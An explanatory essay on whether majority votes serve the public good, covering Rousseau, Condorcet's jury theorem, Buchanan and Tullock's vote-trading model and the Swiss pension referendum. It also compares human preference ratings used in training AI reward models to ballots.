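# Majority preference and the public good, in voting and in training AI reward models

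## What "majority preference" and "the public good" mean

Majority preference is the option that more than half of those asked choose over the alternative. The public good is what serves the members of a group as a whole. (Economists also use "public good" to mean something that nobody can keep others from using, such as street lighting, which is a separate idea.) Democracies settle many questions by counting preferences and treat the result as binding on everyone. So it matters whether the option most people prefer also serves the whole group, or whether a majority can present a partial interest, one that some members share against the rest, as everybody's. Political philosophers have argued about this for centuries. The question has recently come up in artificial intelligence too, because companies train chatbots partly on the pooled ratings of many people.

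A Swiss referendum of 3 March 2024 shows why the question is hard. Voters approved a thirteenth monthly payment each year for the state old-age pension, with 58.3% in favour on a turnout of 58.4% (Federal Statistical Office, 2024). Single pensioners gain up to 2,520 francs a year and married couples up to 3,780, at a total cost of over 4 billion francs, according to Swissinfo's *The Swiss voted for a pension hike* (2026). Workers and employers supply about 70% of the scheme's revenue, and their contributions go directly to current pensioners. The government had warned that the country could not afford the increase, as the BBC reported in *Swiss vote to give themselves a bigger pension* (2024). On the same day, 75% of voters rejected raising the pension age from 65 to 66.

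Some of the evidence suggests that the majority voted in its own interest. A post-vote survey found 78% support among retired people and 40% among those under 34, according to *Older and low-income earners win at the ballot box* (The Swiss Times, 2024). The political scientist Urs Bieri told Swissinfo that on the conservative right the vote had less to do with solidarity than with a feeling of "now it's my turn". A payment to every pensioner is also poorly targeted at poverty, because most pensioners have other income, and those who cannot cover their living costs can already claim supplementary benefits, according to the Swiss government's summary, *Initiative for a 13th OASI pension payment*. On the other hand, two in five of the young voters backed a benefit that they will pay for long before they receive it, and some retired people voted against a payment to themselves. Young people also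 expect to grow old, so they may share an interest in a better pension.

The initiative included no plan to fund the benefit. Parliament proposed to cover part of the cost by raising value-added tax from 8.1% to 8.5%. Voters rejected the increase on 29 November 2026, with 55.2% against in a provisional count reported by the small German-language outlet Pressecop24 in *SCHWEIZ ZAHLT 13. AHV-RENTE* (2026). A majority had approved the benefit, but on a lower turnout a majority refused a tax to help fund it. Both results are clear majority preferences, but whether either served the Swiss as a whole depends on what "the public good" means and which question voters thought they were answering.

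### Rousseau's general will and will of all

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau drew the classic distinction between the general will, which aims at the common interest, and the will of all, which is only the sum of private wills, each aiming at somebody's own advantage. In the chapter *Whether the General Will Is Fallible* (Standard Ebooks edition), he holds that the general will always tends to the public advantage but that the people's deliberations do not always do so, because people want their own good but often fail to see where it lies.

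He then connects the two wills with some rather cryptic arithmetic. If "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another" are removed from all the private wills, the general will remains as the sum of the differences. The chapter has no worked example, but one natural reading is that opposing wishes cancel and shared wishes remain. If a baker wants a safe town and expensive bread, and a labourer wants a safe town and cheap bread, their wishes about bread cancel, which leaves the wish for a safe town. The method can fail if the town has one baker and ten labourers, because the wish for cheap bread then does not cancel. It remains alongside the wish for safety and looks like part of the general will, although it is ten people's interest against one.

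Rousseau meant his conditions to prevent this. He wants citizens to have adequate information and no communication with one another before they vote, so that the total contains many small, independent differences. When citizens form factions, each faction votes as a block, so there are only as many votes as factions. If one faction can outvote the rest, its opinion wins but is still only a private one. Rousseau would prefer to have no factions; failing that, he wants many of roughly equal size, a remedy close to one that James Madison later defended in America. The pension vote suggests a gap in this reasoning. Retired voters did not need to belong to any association to lean heavily the same way, probably because a common interest was enough.

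For Rousseau, the question each citizen answers when voting matters most. In CUNY's modernised text of *The Social Contract*, he says that a man who sells his vote still has the general will in him but answers a different question from the one he was asked. Instead of saying whether a measure benefits the state, the man says whether it benefits some person or party. Rousseau adds that everybody does this in a state close to ruin, where "the meanest interest brazenly helps itself to the sacred name of 'public good'".

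The chapter *Voting*, also in Standard Ebooks' edition, describes how the assembly ought to work. Citizens vote on whether a proposed law conforms to the general will, rather than on whether they approve of it. The count settles the question, and a citizen on the losing side learns that he was mistaken about the general will.

For Rousseau, that last step holds only if the qualities of the general will still reside in the majority. Where they do not, he says, nobody is free, whichever side they take. Without this condition, any majority could tell any minority that it is simply wrong. A defeated voter cannot tell from the result whether the condition is met, because a majority of 58.3% could have judged well or looked after itself.

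Two kinds of remedy, publicity and institutional checks, are meant to make up for this. Publicity requires that votes, reasons or rules be visible to the people they affect. An institutional check is a rule or body that a majority must satisfy before its preference takes effect. Rousseau himself proposes such a check when he says that the winning side should be closer to unanimous on more serious questions, though a majority of one is enough when a decision cannot wait. In Switzerland, a constitutional amendment needs a majority of the cantons as well as of the voters. The pension initiative won both majorities, so this kind of check does not stop an interest that is spread across the whole country.

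### Three meanings of the public good

Rousseau says little about what the common interest is, beyond the preservation and prosperity of the community's members. The philosopher James Hawthorne makes this complaint in *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, where he compares Rousseau's account with those of Aristotle, Locke, Mill and Rawls. At least three meanings of "the public good" are in use, and a policy can serve the public good in one sense but not in another.

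The public good can mean the greatest total welfare. The best option is then the one with the highest sum of gains and losses across everyone concerned, counting how strongly it affects each person, even if some people lose by it. The public good can also mean the interests that all members share, such as peace, safety and health. This is closer to the accounts in Hawthorne's survey, which he reads as agreeing that government should provide the conditions under which citizens can pursue good lives. Or it can mean the correct answer to a question when that answer doesn't depend on the vote, as when a jury decides whether the defendant committed the crime or a panel decides whether a technology is safe.

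Suppose ten households share a building and vote on whether to shut down the lift and divide the money saved. The seven on the lower floors would each gain 100 francs a year, and the three at the top would each lose something they value at 200 francs. The motion passes seven to three. The majority is right by the standard of total welfare, since gains of 700 francs outweigh losses of 600, but wrong by the standard of shared interests, because three households lose so that the other seven can gain. Now suppose the seven voted for closure because they believed the lift was dangerous, and an inspector then finds it safe. The majority was wrong about the facts, but closing the lift still raises total welfare by 100 francs.

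If each top-floor household loses 300 francs instead, the losses come to 900 francs against the same 700 in gains, so the majority's choice also lowers total welfare. The vote is still seven to three, because a ballot doesn't record how much a voter has at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the general result, which it credits to Brighouse and Fleurbaey. Majority rule maximises total welfare when everybody has the same amount at stake. When stakes differ, a weighted vote maximises it, with each person's weight proportional to the difference the decision makes to them. With weights of 100 and 300, the top floor wins by 900 to 700. Real elections hardly ever weight votes this way, partly because nobody can measure the stakes and every voter would have a reason to exaggerate them.

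The three meanings overlap in one respect. Once a group has settled on a standard, there is a correct answer to which of two policies better meets it, even if that answer is hard to find. Hawthorne relies on this when he argues that majorities can be good at finding the better policy. His argument works for Aristotle's idea of the public good, Rawls's, or any other coherent one, but it cannot establish which standard a group should adopt.

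### The view that only the procedure counts

Many theorists doubt that there is a common good for voters to find. In *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, a chapter of a 1942 book reissued in 2006, the economist Joseph Schumpeter denies that there is any uniquely determined common good on which rational argument could bring everyone to agree. He argues that people differ about what life and society should be, and that logic cannot settle those differences. For example, some Americans want their country to arm and fight for what is right around the world, while others think it serves humanity only by attending to its own problems. He adds that even people who share an end disagree about particular measures, as when people who all want health disagree about vaccination.

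The point about ultimate values is the stronger of the two. People disagree about plenty of questions that have answers, so one side in a quarrel over vaccination may still be right. But if people disagree about what would count as a good society, it is much less clear what a correct answer would be.

One response is to define the public good as whatever a fair procedure produces, rather than something that exists apart from the vote. Schumpeter is often linked with this view, though in the chapter he only describes it. He writes that anyone who drops the common good must fall back on confidence in democratic forms whatever their results, and he warns that this position is not easy to hold. In his best example, Napoleon, ruling as a military dictator, made a religious settlement with the pope in 1801 that most of France welcomed and that Schumpeter thought a democratic process would probably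 have failed to reach. Calling that settlement a success requires some standard other than the result of a vote, which counts somewhat against the view.

Proceduralists have a precise account of what makes a procedure fair, at least for a choice between two options. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The rule must give a result for any pattern of votes, treat all voters alike, treat both options alike, and respond to changes of mind in the right direction, so that one voter who switches sides breaks a tie. None of these conditions concerns whether the outcome is good, which is both the argument's appeal and its weakness. The vote on the lift meets all four whether the top floor loses 200 francs or 20,000. With three or more options, even the procedure's fairness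 is less secure, since majorities may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the winner then depends on the order in which the options are put to the vote.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025) defend a milder version in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, which discusses AI tools that summarise public opinion. They argue that the collective will has no form independent of the procedure used to represent it. Polls, elections and AI summaries provide only "reasonable representations", which should guide a people's thinking without binding it. They also describe these representations as fallible attempts to capture something true. It is a little hard to see what a representation could get wrong if the collective will has no form apart from the procedure, and this may be a sign that strict proceduralism is difficult to sustain.

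### Preference and judgment

Much of this dispute arises because a vote can express either a preference or a judgment. A preference is what the voter wants, while a judgment is what the voter thinks is true or best for everyone. A top-floor tenant may want to keep the lift but believe that the building would be better off without it. She would vote against closing it if she voted on her preference, and for closing it if she voted on her judgment. She would use the same ballot paper in either case, and her vote would be counted in the same way.

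Rousseau and John Stuart Mill both want voters to give their judgment of the public good. Hawthorne quotes Mill as saying that a vote has no more to do with the voter's personal wishes "than the verdict of a juryman". The theorists Hawthorne calls preference aggregators think instead that voters report their private interests, and that the idea of a public interest makes sense only as a tally of those reports.

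Which arguments for majority rule apply depends on whether votes express interests or judgments. The argument from total welfare assumes that people vote for what benefits them. Condorcet's jury theorem, the best-known argument that majorities tend to find the correct answer, treats votes as judgments, each somewhat more likely to be right than wrong. Real electorates probably include both kinds of voter, and many people who do a bit of both. The vote total then mixes interests with judgments, so neither argument applies to it without further work.

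### Human ratings as votes

The same ambiguity arises when companies train AI systems on human ratings. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text from an enormous quantity of writing, but this alone does not make it helpful or polite. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a common way to make it more so. Developers show paid or invited annotators a request with two or more possible answers, and the annotators mark which answer is better. The developers use many thousands of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers to a request. They adjust it until the answers that annotators preferred tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. The chatbot then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers' software alters the chatbot step by step so that its answers score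 well, usually with a penalty for changing it too much. No person needs to look at each answer at this stage, because the reward model does the scoring in place of the annotators.

Each comparison works much like a ballot between two options. Fitting the reward model combines the ballots of people who disagree into one set of scores, and the result shapes what the chatbot tells a far larger number of people who took no part. The sort of answer most annotators favour will generally score higher, and, as with the lift, a plain comparison does not record how much the choice matters to anyone. Few annotators probably see themselves as voters, since they rate answers alone, with no visible electorate and no announced result. Instructions may ask them to judge which answer is more accurate or more helpful, but an annotator who likes short, confident answers can easily let that preference decide,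 and the recorded choice will look the same. Someone who picks the shorter answer because it is quicker to read is, in a small way, voting for every later user to get shorter answers.

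## Condorcet's jury and when a majority finds the right answer

If votes express judgments about a question that has a correct answer, one can calculate how often a majority will find it. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, did so in 1785. In his jury theorem, a group chooses by majority vote between two options, exactly one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, independently of the others. When p is above one half, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

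For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is:

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 up to n

Here k is the number of voters who choose correctly, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters from n. With three voters the sum has two terms: p³ for all three being right, and 3p²(1 − p) for exactly two being right. At p = 0.55 these come to 0.166 and 0.408, so the majority is right about 57.5% of the time, and larger groups do much better.

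| Number of voters | Majority is right, if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority is right, if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the votes to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. On average 55% of the voters choose correctly in a group of any size, but the actual share varies less in a large group. It typically differs from 55% by about 5 percentage points among 101 voters and by about 1.6 points among 1,001. The majority is wrong only when the share falls more than 5 points below average, to less than half, which happens fairly often with 101 voters and hardly ever with 1,001.

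The last column shows the same calculation for voters who do slightly worse than chance. A group of 1,001 such voters gets the answer wrong 99.9% of the time. Condorcet thought prejudice could make voters do worse than chance, because people with a mistaken preconception choose wrongly more often than people who guess. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron remarks that the theorem "faces two ways" and quotes Condorcet on prejudice in the exchange published as *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989).

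Condorcet also worried that very large assemblies would contain more ignorance and prejudice than small ones. Suppose that expanding an assembly from 101 members to 1,001 lowers the members' average accuracy from 55% to 51%. The majority's accuracy then drops from 84% to 74%, even though members are still right more than half the time on average. If their average falls to 49%, the majority is right only 26% of the time. Condorcet concluded that an unenlightened people should decide only matters such as security, liberty and property, where personal interest is a good enough guide, or should elect better-informed representatives to decide the rest.

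The result of a vote doesn't show which column of the table applies. Robert Goodin and a co-author point out that if a large electorate splits 60% to 40%, average competence must be either 0.60 or 0.40. So if the Swiss voters of March 2024 were all judging, independently, whether a higher pension would serve the country, they were right either about 58% of the time or about 42%.

Hawthorne's Convincing Majorities Theorem shows that, for someone who already trusts the voters, the winner's margin in votes is evidence that the winner is the better option. If each voter is right 55% of the time, every vote in the margin multiplies the odds in the winner's favour by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. A win by 56 votes to 45 therefore turns even odds into about nine to one. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, the same win makes the odds about nine to one that the losing side was right.

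### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only if there is a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, as there is in a criminal trial. Whether parliament should spend more on health is a harder case, because the answer depends on values as well as facts, and Schumpeter's doubts apply to the values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standard that a society has already settled on is enough, as long as the vote itself doesn't create it. But the theorem is no use to strict proceduralists, who think the majority can't be wrong.

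A more ordinary problem is that the question can be ambiguous. In a presidential election, some voters may ask which candidate would best promote the public good, while others ask which would best satisfy citizens' preferences.

Voters must also do better than chance, though they needn't all be equally good. The majority of a very large group will almost always be right if its members' average chance of being right stays clearly above one half. When voters are unequal, however, adding people doesn't always help, and equal votes may not be the best rule. The social scientists Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld consider a group of nine in which three members are right 90% of the time and six are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 91% of the time. The most accurate rule weights each member by the logarithm of the odds that they are right, which gives the three experts 2.20 votes each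 and the others 0.41 each. This rule is right 97% of the time. When the experts split two to one, the other six can overrule the expert majority only if they are unanimous.

That seems to support giving experts more votes, but somebody would have to identify them. David Estlund, a philosopher who defends democracy partly on the grounds that it makes good decisions, accepts that some citizens judge better than others. He rejects rule by the competent because nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who they are.

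A secret ballot stops people from copying one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent. Voters who heard the same lying witness, learned the same mistaken theory or sat in the same overheated courtroom will tend to be wrong at the same time, as will annotators who work from the same flawed instructions. Deference does more damage, because ten people who copy their leader's vote supply only one judgment. Discussion is less of a threat than it seems. Waldron distinguishes copying a neighbour's choice, which breaks independence, from being persuaded by a neighbour's argument, which can improve a voter's judgment while still letting her vote on it.

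Finally, people must vote for the option they believe to be correct. Even jurors who all want the right verdict can have a reason to vote against their own belief. Suppose a juror on a panel of nine believes the defendant is guilty. She notices that her vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. In that case four competent colleagues think the defendant is innocent, which makes innocence more likely than she had thought, so she votes to acquit. If all nine jurors believe the defendant is guilty and reason this way, they acquit unanimously.

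This strategic reasoning is unstable because each juror assumes that the others are voting sincerely. In a large electorate, the chance of casting the deciding vote is also so small that even a slight wish to be honest outweighs the incentive to vote strategically. Rousseau's citizen who sells his vote is probably a more realistic worry than the strategic juror.

### Many voters and one source

Suppose that 1,001 villagers vote on whether their well is safe, and all of them follow the same laboratory report. If the report is right 55% of the time, the vote is unanimous and is right 55% of the time, no more often than a single villager following the report would be.

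Adding voters can improve accuracy if people sometimes misread the report. Suppose the report is right 90% of the time, and each villager independently reads it correctly 80% of the time. A single villager then votes correctly 74% of the time (72% from reading a correct report correctly and 2% from misreading a wrong one). A majority of 11 villagers is right about 89% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 90%. Adding more villagers can't raise accuracy above 90%, because a majority can correct for misreadings but not for errors in the report itself.

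Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that when all jurors work from the same evidence, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading as the jury grows. They think this condition holds in arguably all courtroom cases and in many expert panels.

More evidence can make a majority more accurate in a way that adding readers of the same evidence can't. If three laboratories were each right 90% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 97% of the time. But independence is an assumption, and if something in the water interferes with the test, all three may report the same wrong result.

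### Why competence and independence are hard to have together

In *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, Dietrich (2008) builds on the problem of shared evidence. He argues that whether each of the theorem's two premises is reasonable depends on what the probabilities refer to, and that no reading of them justifies both premises.

One reading refers to a particular trial, with its own witnesses and evidence. If we hold fixed everything that influences more than one judge, only private influences remain, such as how well each judge slept, so independence is plausible. But we can't be confident that the judges are more likely to be right than wrong in this trial. An innocent defendant may have confessed to protect the real murderer, in which case most of the judges will probably convict. To know that the evidence isn't misleading, an observer would more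 or less have to know whether the defendant is guilty, and then wouldn't need the vote.

The other reading refers to trials in general. Misleading cases are presumably a minority, so it is reasonable to think that judges are right more often than not. But independence fails, because if 99 out of 100 judges got a case wrong, the case was probably misleading, and the next judge will probably get it wrong too. Dietrich objects to defending the theorem by taking competence from trials in general and independence from the particular trial, since "one cannot have it both ways". He makes a similar point about Waldron's defence of discussion. That defence works for a given debate, but across many debates a misleading speech will sometimes persuade most of the listeners.

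Suppose, for example, that 80% of trials are clear and each judge is right 70% of the time in them, while the other 20% are misleading and each judge is right only 30% of the time. Each judge is then right 62% of the time overall. If we put 62% into Condorcet's formula, the majority of 1,001 judges is almost certainly right. But the majority is actually right only about 80% of the time, because it gets nearly every clear case right and nearly every misleading case wrong.

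A majority of 1,001 still does much better than one judge at 62%, or a panel of 11 at 75%, so a good part of the case for majorities survives Dietrich's argument. He and Kai Spiekermann later proved a theorem in which larger groups still do better, but their accuracy need not approach certainty. It replaces the assumption that voters always beat chance with a weaker one, that their competence exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. This seems a better foundation for claims about democracy than Condorcet's original premises, because real electorates share most of their evidence and are sometimes wrong in large numbers.

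### More than two options

*Epistemic democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extends the theorem to plurality voting among more than two options, where the option with the most votes wins even without a majority. Voters can be right less than half the time, as long as they are more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one.

Suppose a region must choose among three sites for a hospital, and each voter has a 40% chance of picking the best site and a 30% chance of picking each of the others. Each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. With 1,001 independent voters, the best site still wins a plurality more than 99.9% of the time, because the wrong votes are split between two sites. But if one inferior site is attractive enough to draw 45% of voters, against 40% for the best one, a larger electorate will choose the inferior site more reliably.

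With three or more options, majority preferences can also form a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Grofman and Feld expect fewer cycles when voters apply a shared standard, because a larger majority should rank two options correctly when the options differ more in value. Estlund is less reassured, because if the common interest is itself a combination of what is good for different individuals, the difficulty may arise in defining it as well as in voting on it.

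### The dispute over Rousseau

The theorem can help make sense of Rousseau's strange claim that an outvoted citizen learns he was mistaken about the general will. Grofman and Feld (1988), in *Rousseau's General Will*, find three ideas in Rousseau that Condorcet shared: there is a common good, citizens sometimes misjudge it, and when they sincerely vote on what it is, the assembly's vote is the most reliable way to find it. If the theorem's conditions hold, an outvoted citizen has a good reason to change his mind. Grofman and Feld are pointing out a likeness between the two theories. Rousseau can't have taken his from Condorcet's essay, which appeared 23 years after *The Social Contract*.

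Grofman and Feld also use the theorem to explain Rousseau's hostility to factions. If nine voters are each right 60% of the time, a majority of them is right 73% of the time. If five of them form a faction, settle their position by majority vote among themselves and then vote together, those five decide every outcome, and the group's accuracy falls to 68%. On this account, a faction is harmful because it reduces the number of independent judgments.

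Estlund thinks this misses the main problem. Members of a faction ask what is good for the faction, so they are answering a different question from everyone else, and their votes can't be pooled with the rest as evidence about the common good. Grofman and Feld largely accept this point in their reply. The distinction matters in practice because a faction that pursues its own interest may do more harm the cleverer it is, whereas a cleverer faction would do less harm if factions merely wasted judgments.

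Waldron doubts that Rousseau thought voters were as competent as the theorem requires. Rousseau calls the people a "blind multitude" and says that the judgment guiding the general will isn't always enlightened. If he thought citizens did worse than chance on difficult questions, the theorem would give him a reason to distrust large assemblies. Waldron hopes discussion can raise voters' chance of being right above one half. Grofman and Feld reply that they never meant to rule out discussion, but they know of only limited evidence that it improves decisions beyond what pooling votes already achieves.

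Wyckoff (2011) raises a more basic objection in *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, arguing that for Rousseau the majority's opinion constitutes the general will and is not merely strong evidence of it. There is then no independent correct answer, and the theorem can't apply. This reading fits the way Rousseau writes as if the outvoted citizen were certainly mistaken, while Condorcet can offer only a high probability. But it is hard to reconcile with Rousseau's view that the people's deliberations can go wrong, or with his condition that the qualities of the general will must still reside in the majority. If the majority's opinion were the general will, that condition would always be met. Grofman and Feld's reading seems to fit better on this point.

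### When voters ask what suits them

Suppose voters ignore Rousseau's question and each asks "what suits me?" A version of the theorem still applies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, but the correct vote now differs from person to person. A voter is right if she picks the option that is in her own interest, and the group is right if it picks the option that is in most people's interest. Under suitable assumptions, large majorities do this very reliably. Although no voter aims at the greatest total welfare, that option also produces it if everyone has the same amount at stake.

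When stakes differ, the same reliability can do harm. Suppose an estate of 1,000 households votes on closing its lift. The 700 households on the lower floors would each gain 100 francs a year and the 300 on the top floors would each lose 300, so the total loss of 90,000 francs would exceed the total gain of 70,000. If each household recognises its own interest only 60% of the time, the expected vote for closure is 540, made up of 420 lower-floor households that see their interest and 120 top-floor households that mistake theirs. Closure would then win more than 99% of the time. If households recognised their interest 90% of the time, the expected vote for closure would rise to 660, and the top floors would be even more certain to lose.

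## A township votes on its roads, and private interests add up to a loss

In the vote on the estate's lift, at least the lower floors gain. But when people vote on a series of questions, each for their own benefit, everyone can end up worse off. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who helped found public choice theory, the economic study of politics, explain how in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that builds on a 1959 article by Tullock.

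They imagine a township of 100 farmers with similar farms. The farmers can reach the state highways only by local roads, and four or five farmers depend on each stretch. Any farmer may propose a repair. All 100 then vote, and if a simple majority approves, all of them pay through the property tax. If the farmers make no deals and each considers only what a given repair would do for him, the township never repairs any local roads, because about 95 farmers would vote against paying for a road they don't use.

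### Kantians and maximizers

A farmer might instead ask what standard of upkeep he would like for every local road, given what it would cost him in tax. He then votes for any repair needed to meet that standard, whether or not he uses the road. Buchanan and Tullock call such farmers "Kantians", after Immanuel Kant's idea that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. If all the farmers vote this way, the township keeps every road at the standard the median farmer favours, with as many farmers wanting more upkeep as wanting less. Other farmers are "maximizers", who vote for every repair to their own road and against all the rest.

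The Kantians vote much as Rousseau wanted citizens to. Each starts from the standard of road upkeep that suits him, so he needn't be selfless, but he applies that standard to everyone. Buchanan and Tullock treat the result as more or less correct rather than ideal, because farmers who want less upkeep than the median still have to pay for the median level.

A farmer can gain by abandoning this rule. If everyone on one road abandons it, they get a better road mostly at other people's expense, and the standard of the other roads falls slightly. Buchanan and Tullock then suppose that 51 maximizers live on some roads and 49 Kantians on others. The maximizers vote down every repair to the Kantians' roads, while the Kantians pay almost half the cost of repairing the maximizers' roads. Buchanan and Tullock predict that at least some of the Kantians will then probably become maximizers too.

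### How deals that help each farmer can hurt them all

The chapter gives no figures for the loss, but an invented example shows how it arises. Suppose the township has 20 roads with five farmers on each. Repairing one road costs each of the 100 farmers 1 dollar and is worth 15 dollars to each of the five who use it. The repair costs 100 dollars in total and is worth 75, so the township would be better off without it.

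The farmers on 11 of the roads now agree to vote for one another's repairs, and all 11 repairs pass by 55 votes to 45. Each member of the deal pays 11 dollars and receives 15, a gain of 4. Each outsider pays 11 dollars and receives nothing. The members gain 220 dollars between them and the outsiders lose 495, so the township loses 275.

So far a majority has exploited a minority, but the farmers don't have to form a single bloc. Suppose the 20 roads lie in a circle, and the farmers on each road trade votes with those on the five roads on either side. Farmers on 11 roads then support each repair, and it passes 55 to 45. Each farmer votes for 11 repairs, which cost him 11 dollars and bring him 15, so he gains 4 dollars from them. The other nine repairs pass against his vote and cost him 9 dollars. Every farmer ends up 5 dollars worse off, and the total loss is 500 dollars.

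Each farmer's bargains make sense for him. He counts the cost of the repairs he agrees to support, but he has no say over the rest and can ignore what his bargains cost the 45 farmers who vote against them. Farmers who refuse to deal do even worse if the others find new partners, because they pay for 19 repairs and get none.

Buchanan and Tullock doubt that the farmers will see where this leads and hold back, because whoever moves first gains in the short run, and restraint makes sense only if each farmer trusts all the others to show it too. Buchanan and Tullock may be too pessimistic about small groups that meet often. In *Repeated Majority Voting*, Macé and Treibich (2024) model committees that vote repeatedly, and find that members sometimes vote against their immediate preference for the group's long-term interest. In their model, repetition can make majority voting considerably more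 efficient. It is less clear that this would work among thousands of voters who can't see who broke the agreement.

The township stands for any government that uses general taxes to pay for benefits to particular places or groups. The pattern requires only that the benefits be more concentrated than the costs. Buchanan and Tullock mention that some American programmes irrigated land in the West to increase farm production while others paid farmers in the Midwest to reduce it. They expect tax systems to show the same pattern, with high general rates and many exemptions for particular groups.

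### Strong and weak preferences

Vote trading can correct a serious fault in majority rule, even though it seems to cause the loss in the township. A simple vote gives equal weight to someone who strongly opposes a measure and someone who slightly favours it, so a lukewarm majority can defeat a minority with much more at stake. (The comparisons used to train reward models usually have the same limitation, since annotators mark which answer they prefer but not how much it matters.) Trading lets people exchange votes on questions they care little about for votes on questions they care about a lot.

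If a repair is worth 25 dollars to each of its five users instead of 15, it yields 125 dollars for a cost of 100, so the township should make it. Without deals, self-interested farmers still reject it by 95 votes to 5. The deals that were harmful in the earlier case now help the township by getting worthwhile repairs approved.

| Result | Repair worth 15 dollars to each user | Repair worth 25 dollars to each user |
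|---|---|---|
| No deals, no repairs | 0 | 0 |
| Deal among 11 roads: each member | +4 | +14 |
| Deal among 11 roads: each outsider | −11 | −11 |
| Deal among 11 roads: whole township | −275 | +275 |
| Deals covering all 20 roads: each farmer | −5 | +5 |
| Deals covering all 20 roads: whole township | −500 | +500 |

The vote on each repair in a deal is 55 to 45 in both columns, so you can't tell from the count, or from the existence of a deal, whether the township gained.

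Trading votes can also block measures that would hurt a minority. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a proposal to deny Southern Democrats free radio time. They think it might well pass in a national referendum, because many voters would support it without caring much. In Congress, they think it would have no chance, because supporters of the threatened group could offer their votes on other bills in exchange for votes against it. Trading changes the result only if the minority cares more than the majority, because a majority that cares at least as much can match any offer.

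Members of a legislature can trade votes openly because they vote in public on a long series of bills. Voters in a referendum can't, since there are too many of them and a secret ballot conceals whether anyone kept a promise. Political parties achieve a similar effect to vote trading when they combine policies into a programme. A voter may dislike most of the programme but still support the party because of the one policy that matters to her.

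Trading can also let a small group buy a majority. Leoni (1991), in *Leoni on Voting and the Market*, describes a decision that would give ten voters out of a hundred 10 dollars each and cost every voter 1 dollar. The ten can refund the dollar to 41 others (Leoni's text says 40, evidently a slip) and win with 51 votes. Each of the ten then spends 5.10 dollars to receive 10, the 41 break even, and the remaining 49 pay a dollar for nothing. The measure passes even though only a tenth of the electorate wanted it for its own sake.

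Economists have looked for more orderly ways to register how much people care. Casella and Macé's *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* reviews several, including quadratic voting, in which the price rises with the square of the number of votes a person buys. One vote might cost 1 dollar, two votes 4 dollars and three votes 9. Each additional vote costs more than the last, so a voter with three times as much at stake as another will buy roughly three times as many votes, if both think an extra vote is equally likely to change the result. This comes close to weighting votes by stakes, which would maximise total welfare. Quadratic voting also favours the rich, because a dollar means less to them.

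### Downs's defence of majority rule

The economist Anthony Downs, whose theory of democracy had influenced Tullock's 1959 article, wrote a reply to it. Grandjean (2019) reconstructs the exchange in *Gordon Tullock on Majority Voting*. Downs began with equality, arguing that if people disagree and can't wait for unanimity, it is better for more voters to tell fewer what to do than the other way round. Under a two-thirds rule, 34% of voters can block the other 66%, so each minority voter counts for as much as 1.94 majority voters.

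Leoni objects that majority rule doesn't give equal weight either, because the winning 51 voters count as if they were 100 and the losing 49 count for nothing. That seems unfair to Downs, since somebody loses under any rule when people want incompatible things. Still, Downs's argument isn't quite right, because a two-thirds rule does treat all voters alike under May's conditions for a fair procedure. It fails instead to treat the two options alike, since it favours leaving things as they are. Whether that is a fault depends on how much harm acting does compared with doing nothing.

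Downs's (1961) reply also challenges the model itself. Downs lists seven assumptions behind it and thinks only two hold in most democracies: that majorities decide, and that governments can tax everyone to benefit a few. Citizens rarely vote directly on single projects or bargain with one another over them. Many public services, such as prisons and mental hospitals, benefit the whole community rather than the people on one road.

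Downs blames the loss on voting for each project separately, and the invented figures partly support him. If the farmers voted on all 20 wasteful repairs together, each would stand to lose 5 dollars and the package would fail 100 to 0. But a package of only 11 repairs would still pass 55 to 45. Combining the votes prevents a loss for everybody, but a majority can still gain at a minority's expense.

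Downs thinks elections deal with part of the remaining problem. A representative who comes home with a bad bargain risks losing his seat, so representatives have a reason to agree on a law that sets the same standard of repair for all roads, which would in effect require them to act like Kantians. Leoni doubts that voters would punish a representative so reliably, because he can always claim that his next round of deals will turn out better. Buchanan and Tullock also think a general formula is feasible only for closely related decisions, such as how well to repair each of a township's roads. A national government has no such formula for weighing a harbour against aid to another country.

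Downs argued in 1960 that democratic budgets tend to be too small. Voters have little reason to learn about policies that don't obviously affect them, so they may notice their taxes more than the distant benefits those taxes buy. The township overspends instead, because its farmers see exactly what they get. Which error is more common is an empirical question that the road model can't settle.

Buchanan and Tullock's preferred remedy was to require more than a simple majority for some decisions. If a repair needed 80 of the 100 votes, a deal would have to cover 16 roads, and each member would pay 16 dollars for a benefit of 15, so nobody would join. But the rule would also let 21 farmers block a worthwhile repair.

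### Why no majority of 51 is safe

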